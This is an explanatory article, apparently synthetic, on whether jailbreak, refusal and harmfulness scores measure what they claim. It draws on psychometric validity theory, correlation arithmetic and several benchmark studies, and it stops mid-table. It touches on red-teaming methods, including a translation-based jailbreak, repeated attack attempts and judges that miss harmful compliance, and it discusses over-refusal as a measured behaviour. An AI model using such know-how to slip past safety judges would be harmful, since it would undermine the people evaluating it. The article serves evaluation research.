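# Construct validity of AI safety metrics: testing what jailbreak, refusal and harmfulness scores measure

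## Safety scores and what it means for one to be valid

Developers train large language models to decline requests that could help someone do harm, and they report the results as numbers. Most of these numbers come from benchmarks. A benchmark pairs a set of prompts with a metric, which is a rule that turns a model's responses into a score. Safety scores now influence checks before a model's release, purchasing guidelines and the model cards in which developers describe their products. Yet Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* that people rarely audit what the scores measure.

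A score's construct is the property it should reflect, such as a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that construct. Psychologists have long had to establish it for their own tests, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. They infer these traits from a person's answers and then have to show that the inference is sound.

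### From a request to a score

Two prompts can have similar wording but opposite purposes. For example, one asks for a text message that will trick the user's grandmother into revealing her bank password, and the other asks for a text message that will warn her about people who try this. An evaluator sends both prompts to the model, stores the responses and passes them to a judge, which is whatever labels a response.

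The simplest judge is a string match, which searches the response for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". It takes almost no compute, but it misses refusals phrased in unusual words and mislabels responses that open with an apology and then supply the message anyway. A classifier is a model trained on responses that people have labelled. A language model can also judge each response against written instructions or a grading scale. Human judges are the slowest and most expensive, and they too disagree about borderline responses.

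If the model declines to write the trick message, that response adds to its refusal rate. If it also declines to write the warning, that response adds to its over-refusal rate. The evaluator may then repeat the harmful request as a jailbreak attempt, an input designed to get an answer that the model would otherwise withhold. Suppose the model now agrees, but produces two vague sentences that would fool nobody. A judge that looks only for refusal will count the attempt as a success, while a judge that grades harmfulness, meaning how much the response would help someone do harm, will give it a mark near zero. With 100 prompts of each kind and invented results, the arithmetic looks like this:

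| Score | Responses used | Judge's question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 100 to harmful requests | Did the model decline? | 85 declined: 85% |
| Over-refusal rate | 100 to harmless look-alikes | Did the model decline? | 12 declined: 12% |
| Attack success rate | 100 to jailbreak attempts | Did the attempt succeed? | 40 succeeded: 40% |
| Harmfulness score | The same 100 to jailbreak attempts | How helpful is this for doing harm, from 0 to 1? | 10 marked 0.9, 30 marked 0.1, 60 marked 0: mean 0.12 |

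The 40% attack success rate and the 0.12 harmfulness score come from the same hundred responses. Someone who saw only the first would probably think the model was more dangerous than someone who saw only the second would.

The judge and the cut-off are therefore part of the metric. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University, includes results on HarmBench, a set of 400 prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour. Two language models grade each response on a five-point scale, and HELM Safety averages their grades. In their analysis, Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks. A looser cut-off could have turned some fails into passes. HarmBench's original scoring procedure uses a classifier to calculate an attack success rate, and the researchers caution that their findings might not apply to it.

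### Reliability, correlation and a score that measures the wrong thing

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. A reliable refusal score comes out much the same when the evaluator repeats the test on another day or swaps in similar prompts. Researchers usually express this consistency as a correlation between two sets of scores for the same models. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

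where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two scores of model $i$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over all models. It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when there is no straight-line relation. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the models' ranks, so it registers only whether the two sets of scores put the models in the same order. If five models score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on one metric and 1, 2, 4, 8 and 40 on another, the Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is about 0.81.

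In a hypothetical example, an evaluator uses a string match to measure the refusal rates of five models on Monday and again on Tuesday. A person then reads the Monday responses and records which ones are actually refusals.

| Model | String match, Monday | String match, Tuesday | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 88% | 65% |
| B | 80% | 81% | 80% |
| C | 70% | 71% | 60% |
| D | 60% | 58% | 75% |
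| E | 50% | 52% | 70% |

The two string-match columns have a Pearson correlation of 0.99 and a Spearman correlation of 1, so the score is highly reliable. Both correlations between the Monday string match and the person's labels are −0.1. Model A apologises a lot and then often answers, while model E often declines without using any of the phrases on the list. The score repeats so well because each model behaves the same way from one day to the next. If the person's labels are right, the score reliably measures apologising but is almost useless for judging which of these models refuses more.

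A latent trait is an unobserved quantity that a statistician estimates from the pattern of responses. If models that decline one harmful request also tend to decline the others, a single latent trait may summarise most of the differences between them. Stewart and colleagues distinguish the latent trait, which they call a "latent dimension", from the construct. The construct is the theoretical attribute, and the latent trait is the statistical axis that represents it. The data do not determine what the axis should be called. For example, string-match labels for the five models above might well yield a single latent trait that it would be wrong to call "refusal".

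### Four accounts of validity

Three American professional associations in education and psychology define validity in their testing *Standards* as the degree to which "evidence and theory" support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use (quoted in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). Theorists have disagreed about what that support consists of and whether this is the right definition.

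The term construct validity comes from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should investigate before they publish a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained the reasoning in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Some tests have an obvious criterion. An employer, for example, can compare aptitude test scores with later job performance. For an attribute such as anxiety, no single outside measure is good enough to serve as the standard, so the investigator has to argue from many indirect measures.

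Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That figure needs no interpretation as a statement about sweating, but it does as evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. In their example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and patients with an anxiety diagnosis score higher than other groups. Its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which makes the ambition explanation hard to defend.

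A theory of anxiety justifies the conclusion because it predicts the correlations that appeared and no others. Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, from a Greek-derived word that means "lawful" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*). Its laws connect constructs with one another and with things people can observe, and at least some of these laws must involve observations. The network also determines how to interpret a test's statistics. High correlations among the test's items support validity only if the theory predicts them, and Cronbach and Meehl warn that high internal consistency may even lower validity.

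On this account, the developer of a refusal score would have to publish a small theory of refusal. The theory might predict that the score rises after a model is trained to decline harmful requests more often, that it agrees with careful human labels, and that it correlates only weakly with how often a model apologises. The theory must be specific enough for others to reject. If one researcher counts a watered-down answer as a refusal and another does not, evidence that satisfies one will count against the score for the other. Successful predictions would let the developer keep claiming, provisionally, that the score measures refusal, but repeated failures would refute the claim.

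Cronbach and Meehl also wanted to estimate, or at least bound, how much of the variance in a score the construct explains. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the creativity test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. The same calculation would work for a refusal score and any feature that should be independent of refusal under the theory of refusal.

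Samuel Messick, of the American test publisher Educational Testing Service, thought it a mistake to treat different kinds of evidence as different kinds of validity. His 1995 paper *Validity of Psychological Assessment* describes validity as one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation of scores and the actions people take on them. The judgement applies to what the scores mean, never to the test alone. Messick named two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a test is too narrow, such as a refusal benchmark containing only blunt one-line requests in English. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the intended construct affects the scores. Messick specified that this excess variance is *reliable*, so repeating the test would not expose the fault in the string match described above.

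The irrelevant influence can make a score too low or too high. Poor readers get invalidly low marks on a history test with difficult wording, and some musicians get invalidly high marks for sight-reading because they already know the piece. Similarly, a model's refusal score is invalidly low if it declines in phrases that aren't on the scorer's list, and a model may score invalidly high if its training data happened to include the benchmark's prompts.

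Messick divided the evidence into six aspects, and he expected anyone who left one out to defend the omission. For a refusal score they come to roughly the following:

- content: whether the prompts cover the important kinds of harm in reasonable proportion
- substantive: whether the model declines because of the harm in a request, or because of a trigger word
- structural: whether adding all the prompts into one total fits the way refusals actually go together
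- generalizability: whether the result holds for other prompts, occasions and judges
- external: whether the score goes with other measures of refusal and stays distinct from measures of other things, which is what the multitrait-multimethod matrix tests
- consequential: what happens when people act on the score

The consequential aspect of validity is easy to overstate, because a bad outcome counts against a score's validity only when a flaw in the measurement caused it. Suppose a hospital buys the model with the highest refusal score and finds that it will not answer nurses' questions about overdoses. If the score was high because the judge had marked harmless medical prompts as harmful, the outcome counts against the score's validity. If the score accurately measured refusal of harmful requests but the hospital needed a different quality, Messick would call the outcome a policy problem.

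Such a broad judgement gives an evaluator a lot to do and little guidance on where to start. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) complained that researchers without guidance tend to collect whatever evidence is most convenient. He proposed first writing out the interpretive argument, which is the chain of inferences and assumptions that leads from the score to the decision, and then testing it with a validity argument that concentrates on the most doubtful links.

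Kane's example is an algebra test used to place first-year students in either calculus or a remedial course. The stated assumptions are that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the relevant algebra without much error, and that the cut-off is in the right place. One unstated assumption is that the remedial course teaches what its students lack. Kane thought faults were more likely to lie in the assumptions than in the logic, and that unstated assumptions were especially troublesome.

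Suppose a company will release a model only if it refuses 95% of a benchmark's harmful requests. This rule assumes that the judge labels refusals correctly. It also assumes that the benchmark's prompts represent a much larger set of similar ones, which Kane calls generalization, and that a model that refuses harmful requests under test will also refuse them in ordinary use, which he calls extrapolation. The company must also assume that 95% is the right threshold, which in turn assumes that a refusal prevents harm. That may be false if the user can get the same answer elsewhere. Kane would want the company to focus on the weakest of these assumptions. If that is extrapolation, more evidence that the judge is accurate would do little to justify the decision.

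Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected most of this framework. In their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Correlations with other attributes are irrelevant, and validation should study how the attribute produces the score. Their definition also does not obviously allow a test to be somewhat valid, whereas Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, had called validity "a matter of degree, not all or none".

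For a refusal score, this is the most demanding of the four accounts. It requires showing that models have a tendency to refuse harmful requests and that changing this tendency changes the score. AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists here because they can retrain a model and test it again. Stewart and colleagues, who adopt the definition, regard refusal as a strong candidate for a real attribute because an identifiable training process produces it. They tested whether a single attribute could explain HELM Safety's HarmBench scores, but did not test causation. One latent trait was not enough to account for the results of 81 models. A quarter of the prompts ask for copyrighted text, and Stewart and colleagues argue that whether a model reproduces such text depends mostly on what it memorised in training.

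Kane was not persuaded that a test must measure a real attribute to be valid. Zhao's *Measuring the non-existent* quotes his protest that in many testing situations "talk of Truth seems hollow". This disagreement matters in practice if refusal turns out to be several separate habits, say one for weapons, one for fraud and one for copyright. Borsboom and colleagues would then have to say that a single refusal score is not a valid measure of refusal. On Kane's approach, a company could still defend the score for a limited purpose if each step of its argument held. Stewart and colleagues allow something similar, despite their choice of definition. They accept that a composite score can rank models on overall safety, which is enough for some purposes, but it cannot show that one model is safer than another on any particular behaviour.

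## What agreement with an existing metric shows

Developers usually defend a new safety metric by showing that it agrees with a measure people already trust, such as a leaderboard, an older judge or a set of human labels. They score the same models or responses both ways and report a correlation or the percentage of labels that match. If both measures are meant to measure the same trait, psychologists count agreement between them as evidence of convergent validity.

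*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "benchmark agreement testing" for checking a new benchmark against established ones, and describes it as the most common way to validate a new benchmark for language models. Developers who want a benchmark to measure something that others neglect cite *low* agreement in its favour. Either result can therefore seem to support the metric, unless the developer says in advance which one would count against it.

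### GETA and its reference scores

GETA is a system that tests language models for social bias, ethics and toxic output. It generates new questions during the test and adjusts their difficulty to each model, which makes it unlikely that a model has seen them in training. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Raising the Bar*, used it to score eight models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-7B. They acknowledged that nobody can observe a model's true score, so they correlated GETA's scores with three kinds of reference scores:

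- two public safety leaderboards, Enkrypt AI and DecodingTrust (average agreement 0.89)
- further questions that GETA's own generator wrote and other models reworded (0.94)
- three newer datasets (0.79)

These figures make the agreement look stronger than it is, because Jiang and colleagues rescaled the correlations from the usual −1 to 1 range to run from 0 to 1. Two unrelated sets of scores get 0.5 on this scale. For toxicity, the agreement with the leaderboards is 0.79, which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.58. An appendix gives the 90% confidence interval as −0.46 to 0.95, which is what the standard formula produces for a sample of five models. The interval includes zero, so GETA's toxicity scores may not agree with the leaderboards at all.

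The two leaderboards also give conflicting verdicts on toxicity tests. This table converts the results for GETA and three rival methods back to ordinary correlations:

| Method of testing toxicity | Correlation with Enkrypt AI | Correlation with DecodingTrust |
|---|---|---|
| GETA | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Older adaptive test | 0.51 | −0.24 |
| Adaptive test with a learned selection rule | −0.43 | 0.39 |
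| Fixed set of questions | 0.03 | −1.00 |

The older adaptive test is the best of the four when judged by Enkrypt AI's scores, but it is misleading when judged by DecodingTrust's, which also show the fixed questions ranking the models in almost exactly the reverse order. Some of this disagreement is probably chance, given so few models, but a developer who consulted only one leaderboard would not have seen it. General benchmarks have the same problem. Perlitz and colleagues found that the popular benchmark Alpaca v2 had a rank correlation of 0.82 with one plausible reference and 0.57 with another. The correlations also change with the set of models.

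Jiang and colleagues ran a better check, in which five people with experience of AI safety talked to two models at a time and compared how well the models' responses conformed to human values. GETA's scores correlated 0.83 with the resulting rankings for bias, 0.93 for commonsense ethics and 0.95 for toxicity. The older adaptive test did about as well on toxicity, at 0.96. But the annotators could choose between their own questions and GETA's, so the check was not fully independent of GETA.

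### How often developers check validity at all

The GETA paper offers more evidence of validity than many benchmark papers do. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Twenty-nine experts answered questions about each article's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

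Bean and colleagues found that about 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but they considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. They mention "harmlessness" as a typical example from alignment benchmarks. If two developers mean different things by harmlessness, it is hard to say how strongly their benchmarks should correlate.

The review ends with eight recommendations:

- Define the phenomenon precisely, say what the definition leaves out, and measure any components separately.
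- Measure only that phenomenon. For example, check whether a model loses marks because it cannot produce the required answer format.
- Choose tasks that represent the whole range of possible tasks, preferably by random or stratified sampling.
- When reusing an older dataset, report its limitations and compare results on the old and new versions.
- Check whether models have seen the questions in training, and keep some questions private.
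- Report uncertainty and use statistical tests when comparing models.
- Analyse the errors to see whether they come from the phenomenon or from something else.
- Justify the benchmark's construct validity by connecting its tasks and metric to the definition and to real uses.

The checklist for the last recommendation includes a comparison with existing evaluations that covers differences as well as similarities. A developer who reports only a high correlation has therefore done a small part of what the checklist requires.

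The percentages describe language-model benchmarks in general, since only 8.1% of the articles were about alignment. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Most articles had one main reviewer, and when a second person reviewed 46 of them, the two agreed only moderately (chance-corrected agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect).

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 38% explicitly ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or societal standard.

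### Two high correlations do not guarantee a third

Suppose a new refusal metric correlates 0.8 with an old one, and careful research has shown that the old one correlates 0.8 with the construct, the actual tendency to refuse harmful requests. The new metric's correlation with the construct could still be as low as 0.28.

To see why, let $N$ be the new metric, $O$ the old metric and $C$ the construct, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Let $a$ be the correlation between $N$ and $O$, and $b$ the correlation between $O$ and $C$. Both $N$ and $C$ then split into a part that $O$ predicts and a remainder:

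$$N = aO + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,U \qquad\qquad C = bO + \sqrt{1-b^2}\,V$$

The remainders $U$ and $V$ have variance 1 and do not correlate with $O$. Multiplying the two expressions and taking the average gives

$$r_{NC} = ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;r_{UV}$$

The correlation between the remainders, $r_{UV}$, can be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. With $a = b = 0.8$, the formula becomes $0.64 + 0.36\,r_{UV}$, which ranges from 0.28 to 1.

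| New with old | Old with construct | New with construct, lowest possible | New with construct if the remainders are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The lowest value requires the remainders to be exact opposites, which is unlikely, but a strong negative relation between them is easy to imagine. Suppose the old metric is a string match that misses terse refusals. A new metric with a longer list of apologetic phrases will agree well with it. But the longer list further raises the scores of models that apologise relative to those of models that refuse tersely, so the new metric is even worse at measuring the refusals that the old one missed.

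Perlitz and colleagues mention researchers who treated a correlation of 0.7 or 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement. The table suggests that such thresholds are too low to infer a new metric's validity from an old one's. Even if the old metric correlated 0.9 with the construct, the new one would have to correlate about 0.98 with the old to guarantee a correlation of 0.8 with the construct. A correlation of 0.8 may also be common. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* compared 89 benchmarks across 32 models and found that performance correlations were "uniformly high". Perlitz and colleagues therefore advise comparing a benchmark's correlation with a reference to other benchmarks' correlations with the same reference.

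Researchers in psychology and management have also treated different measures of one construct as interchangeable. *Understanding the Impact of Convergent Validity on Research Results* (2010) points out that such measures rarely converge perfectly, and that even modest departures from perfect convergence have consequences for research.

### Agreement that comes from a shared judge

The remainders can also push agreement up. If two metrics use the same judge, they will share its mistakes, and those mistakes will make the scores more alike. A simple model separates the sources of a score:

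$$\text{score} = \text{trait} + \text{method} + \text{error}$$

The trait is the construct that the metric should measure. The method part comes from the way of measuring it, for example a judge's habit of marking every response with a disclaimer as safe. The error part is random and changes from one test to the next. If the three parts are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the score, so each part has a share and the shares add up to 1. When the new and old metrics measure the same trait with the same judge, the correlation between them is

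$$r = \sqrt{t_\text{new}\,t_\text{old}} + \sqrt{m_\text{new}\,m_\text{old}}$$

where $t$ is a metric's trait share and $m$ its method share. If the two metrics have the same shares, this reduces to $t + m$.

Now imagine two developers. Each compares a new metric with an older one that has the same judge and the same shares.

| | Trait share | Method share | Error share | Agreement, same judge | Agreement, unrelated judge | Correlation with the trait |
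|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Metric B | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Metric B has the higher agreement, at 0.80 against 0.75, but it is a much worse measure of the trait. (The correlation with the trait is the square root of the trait share.) Agreement is highest for the metric that most resembles the standard, including its faults. If both developers had used B's older counterpart as the standard, the gap would have been wider, because A's agreement would have fallen to 0.67.

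If the old metric used an unrelated judge, the method parts would no longer match, and agreement would drop to 0.60 for A and 0.25 for B. This drop would reveal the problem, which is the main reason to compare metrics that use different methods. Perlitz and colleagues recommend averaging several reference benchmarks. This makes agreement figures more stable, but it does not reveal the problem if all the references depend on the same judge.

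GETA's results agreed more closely with questions from its own generator (ordinary correlations of 0.93 for bias, 0.83 for ethics and 0.90 for toxicity) than with newer datasets built by other researchers (0.67, 0.64 and 0.44). The shared generator could explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it, because the newer datasets may also measure slightly different things. Even the leaderboard comparison has some overlap, since DecodingTrust takes its toxicity prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that also supplied a fifth of the toxicity questions Jiang and colleagues used to train GETA's generator.

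A shared method sometimes adds very little to a correlation. In an analysis of attitude tests, Replication Index, a blog on research methods in psychology, estimated that it added 0.0022 to a correlation of 0.52. But a researcher cannot tell from a correlation of 0.80 alone whether it comes mostly from the trait or mostly from the judge. The researcher also needs evidence that the metric is distinct from measures of other traits, which is called discriminant validity. According to Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base*, neither agreement nor discriminant validity is enough without the other.

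### Correcting for unreliable scores

Random error has the opposite effect to a shared method, because it lowers the correlation between two measures. A new metric can look worse than it is simply because the human labels it is compared with are noisy. The standard correction for this effect, which statisticians call attenuation, is

$$r_\text{corrected} = \frac{r_\text{observed}}{\sqrt{\text{rel}_x \times \text{rel}_y}}$$

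where $\text{rel}_x$ and $\text{rel}_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. If a new metric has a reliability of 0.80, the human labels have a reliability of 0.75 and the observed correlation is 0.60, the corrected correlation is $0.60/\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.77.

The corrected correlation depends heavily on using the right reliability. Jiang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.76 between their annotators. If that is the reliability of the human scores, and GETA's own scores contain no error, the correction raises GETA's correlation with the human scores from 0.83 to 0.96 for bias and from 0.95 to an impossible 1.09 for toxicity. The mistake is to use the reliability of one annotator for scores that combine five. If 0.76 is the typical correlation between two annotators, the combined scores have a reliability of about $5 \times 0.76/(1 + 4 \times 0.76) = 0.94$, and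 the corrected correlations are 0.86 for bias and 0.98 for toxicity.

Correcting for unreliability also doesn't remove the shared judge's effect, because the judge's habits are the same each time and so count as reliable variance. Metric A's reliability is 0.75 and metric B's is 0.80, the same as their agreement with their older counterparts, so the formula gives a corrected correlation of exactly 1 for both. A developer might therefore announce that B agrees perfectly with the established metric once measurement error is removed, even though B is a poor measure of the trait.

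### Standards that nobody has validated

The correlation between the old metric and the construct, treated as known so far, is often unknown in AI safety. Yu and colleagues found that the "truth" behind a safety score typically comes from an automated labeller or a language-model judge. They describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which prompts stand in for an abstract idea of safety and numerical scores stand in for the responses. In their demonstration benchmark, on teenagers' mental health, they checked the language-model judge against an expert on 30 items, and the two agreed on 77%. A sample that small is compatible with a true agreement rate of anywhere from about 60% to nearly 90%.

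Some established judges are badly wrong. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) reports that certain language-model graders understate jailbreak success more than twentyfold. In the study, every dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every word) with 7 to 9 billion parameters undercounted harmful compliance. On one set of responses, the undercounting was severe enough to produce a rate of 0.0%, although larger judges and human annotators found substantial compliance. If such a grader were the standard, an accurate new judge would look faulty, and another small model that made the same errors would look valid.

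Established judges also disagree with one another. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compared several judges' verdicts on the same responses and found only moderate correlations, even between judges of the same style. It concludes that nobody should treat an attack success rate from a single judge as ground truth. *MultiBreak* (2026) applied two recently released judges to the same jailbreak benchmark, and for two of the models tested, the judges' attack success rates differed by about 30%.

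The prompts in an older benchmark can also be flawed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that some jailbreak studies count answers to prompts that are supposed to be harmful but aren't.

When developers validate each metric against the one before it, uncertainty accumulates. If metric A correlates 0.8 with the construct, metric B correlates 0.8 with A, and metric C correlates 0.8 with B, these three correlations alone mean that C's correlation with the construct can be as low as −0.35. If the variation left unexplained at each step is unrelated to that at the other steps, C's correlation with the construct is about 0.51.

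### One name for several measurements

An agreement study can also go wrong because two metrics with the same name may measure different things. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and records how each metric works, including its judge and how it combines results. Among metrics for attack success, some count every successful jailbreak, some count repeated uses of the same strategy only once, some grade the severity of the response, and some measure how much a defence reduces the model's vulnerability. "Safety score" can mean that a model never leaked forbidden information, or it can mean a weighted average of medical safety ratings.

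Refusal metrics can rate the same behaviour in opposite ways. A model that declines every request gets the best possible refusal rate, 100%, and the worst possible over-refusal rate, also 100%. Solanke has not counted how many metrics in the catalogue share a name but differ in method, so these examples do not show how common the problem is.

The number of attempts can affect the reported attack success rate as much as the choice of judge. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has an independent 5% chance of success. An evaluator who makes one attempt per request will report a rate of about 5%. An evaluator who makes ten attempts and counts a success if any of them works will report about 40%, because $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveyed 373 studies and found that organisations use different attempt budgets, judges and testing protocols, which makes their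 results hard to compare.

Solanke also describes the reverse case, where metrics with different names are nearly the same measurement. For example, the NESSiE benchmark reports a safety score, a helpfulness score and a combined score, all based on the same pairs of test cases and the same keyword matching. A developer who cited a correlation between the safety score and the combined score as evidence of validity would partly be correlating the safety score with itself.

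### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement testing is still attractive because it takes little work. If scores for the same models are already public, a developer needs no new human labels and can do the calculation in an afternoon. The test can also reveal mistakes early, such as a scale that runs in the wrong direction.

The value of agreement with an existing metric depends mostly on how well that metric measures the construct. If careful human labelling or other strong evidence has shown that the existing metric correlates 0.95 with the construct, a new metric that correlates 0.95 with the existing one must correlate at least about 0.81 with the construct. Low agreement with such a standard is even more informative. A new metric that correlated only 0.2 with it could not correlate more than about 0.50 with the construct. The developer would first have to rule out unreliability as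 the cause, but if both scores were reliable, the low correlation would be strong evidence that the new metric measures the construct poorly.

Careful researchers also report how uncertain the agreement is and what else might explain it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful behaviour by AI agents, had a correlation of 0.72 with jailbreak safety after adjusting for two tests of knowledge, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. The paper calls this only "conditional convergent evidence" because the two measures overlap in what they cover and some agent results were missing.

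Agreement is the right test when a new metric only has to reproduce an old one. For example, a company might want to shorten a 400-prompt benchmark to 40 prompts, perhaps selected with item response theory, so that it costs a tenth as much to run. The company then needs to show only that the short version reproduces the long version's scores, which the correlation between them measures directly. In the formula above, the old score takes the place of the construct, so $b$ equals 1 and the uncertain term disappears.

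Even then, the developer should test the short version on models that were not used to build it. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which tests whether language models can build efficient benchmarks, does this by hiding some models' reference scores until the new benchmark is finished. It then collects fresh responses and checks how often the new benchmark ranks pairs of models in the same order as the original. It counts pairs that include a hidden model separately, so that good agreement on familiar models cannot hide poor agreement on new ones. It also checks whether scores keep the original scale and separation between models, since a short test could preserve the ranking while making a large difference in safety look small. A short version that passes these checks can replace the long one, but it will share any validity problems the long one has.

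## Defining jailbreak success, refusal and harmfulness as separate things

Suppose a refusal score correlates 0.6 with a harmlessness score (a harmfulness score reversed so that higher means safer). That looks low if the developer thinks both scores measure one general trait of safety, but it may be too high if refusal and harmfulness are separate constructs, perhaps because using one judge for both scores inflated the correlation. Researchers need to define the constructs and predict how strongly they should correlate before they can tell whether the figure supports the metrics.

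### Four kinds of response to a harmful request

*WildGuard* (2024), which introduced an open moderation tool, separates three questions about an exchange: whether the request is harmful, whether the model refused, and whether the response is harmful. A model can refuse a harmless request or give a harmless answer to a harmful one.

The second case has become more common because some developers no longer train models simply to refuse. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that rewards safe and helpful output, whereas older methods taught models to judge the user's intent. GPT-5 gives fewer flat refusals than its predecessor, o3, and more safe redirections and partial answers without actionable detail. This change would lower a refusal score and so look like a loss of safety, although OpenAI found that the remaining failures were less severe.

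If a user asks for the text message to trick his grandmother, as in the earlier example, the response could be:

- a clear refusal, which supplies nothing towards the message
- a harmless partial answer, such as a general account of how these scams work and how to guard against them
- an incompetent attempt, which would fool nobody
- useful harmful help, in this case a convincing message

Whether a response counts as a safety failure depends on the metric:

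| Response | String match for refusal phrases | Judge of refusal | Judge of harmful content | Judge of usefulness for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | No, if the phrase is on the list | No | No | No |
| Harmless partial answer | Usually | Depends on the instructions | No | No |
| Incompetent attempt | Usually | Yes | Often | Barely |
| Useful harmful help | Yes, unless it includes an apology | Yes | Yes | Yes |

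Most of the disagreement is in the two middle rows. In an example from *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), someone asked a model for an advertisement encouraging children to eat laundry detergent. The model warned about the dangers instead, but it used none of the stock refusal phrases, so the string match recorded a successful jailbreak.

Careful instructions do not resolve this, because researchers define compliance differently. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) counts a response as non-compliance if it does not deliver what the user requested, even if it is useful in some other way. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) has a category called safe compliance, which includes answers that correct a harmful premise. The warning about detergent could therefore count as non-compliance in the first study and compliance in the second.

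Scoring errors are larger when a model tries to comply but fails to give a useful answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested a translation-based attack on 50 requests and three models. Its success rate was 96.0% when scored by string matching, but 2.7% when scored by a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were. When the researchers read one model's final responses, they found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English.

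In *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) call a response harmful only if some part of it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for achieving its goal. They tested about 20 metrics on responses that lacked at least one of these properties. The language-model judges recognised refusals well but often misjudged empty agreement, such as a promise of a step-by-step guide that never follows. One judge gave such responses an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1, despite explicit instructions to treat them as safe.

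A response can also be detailed, confident and wrong. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a judge that splits an answer into steps and checks whether they are correct. It reclassified many apparent jailbreak successes as invalid. A judge that checks only whether an answer is plausible will miss these errors, and so might a human without the relevant expertise.

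Some responses fit more than one category, or none. When a model apologises and then writes the requested message anyway, *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) labels the response harmful compliance, because a refusal phrase does not cancel the help given. In an example from *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), the model repeats the user's text with one comma added, which neither declines the request nor helps with it. The refusal rate and the harmful compliance rate therefore need not add up to 100%, so an evaluator cannot calculate one from the other.

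### When two attack success rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues treat the reported success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on which responses truly count as success, what population of requests the test prompts represent, what resources the attacker has, and how the evaluator combines several attempts into one verdict per request.

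The paper considers two rates comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its own probability accurately (measurement validity). It gives a parallel from medicine, where nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The populations of requests may differ if that difference is the point of the comparison. For example, it makes sense to compare fraud with hate speech using requests from real users, but not using easy prompts for one and hard prompts for the other.

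The rule for combining attempts is called aggregation. The earlier example of ten attempts gave every request the same chance of success. If each request $i$ has its own chance $p_i$, and one success in $K$ independent attempts is enough, the expected attack success rate over $n$ requests is

$$\text{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

This depends on how the chances of compliance are spread over the requests, not only on their average. For example, two models might receive the same 100 requests. Model A always complies with 20 of them and never with the other 80, while Model B has a 10% chance of complying with each one.

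| | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
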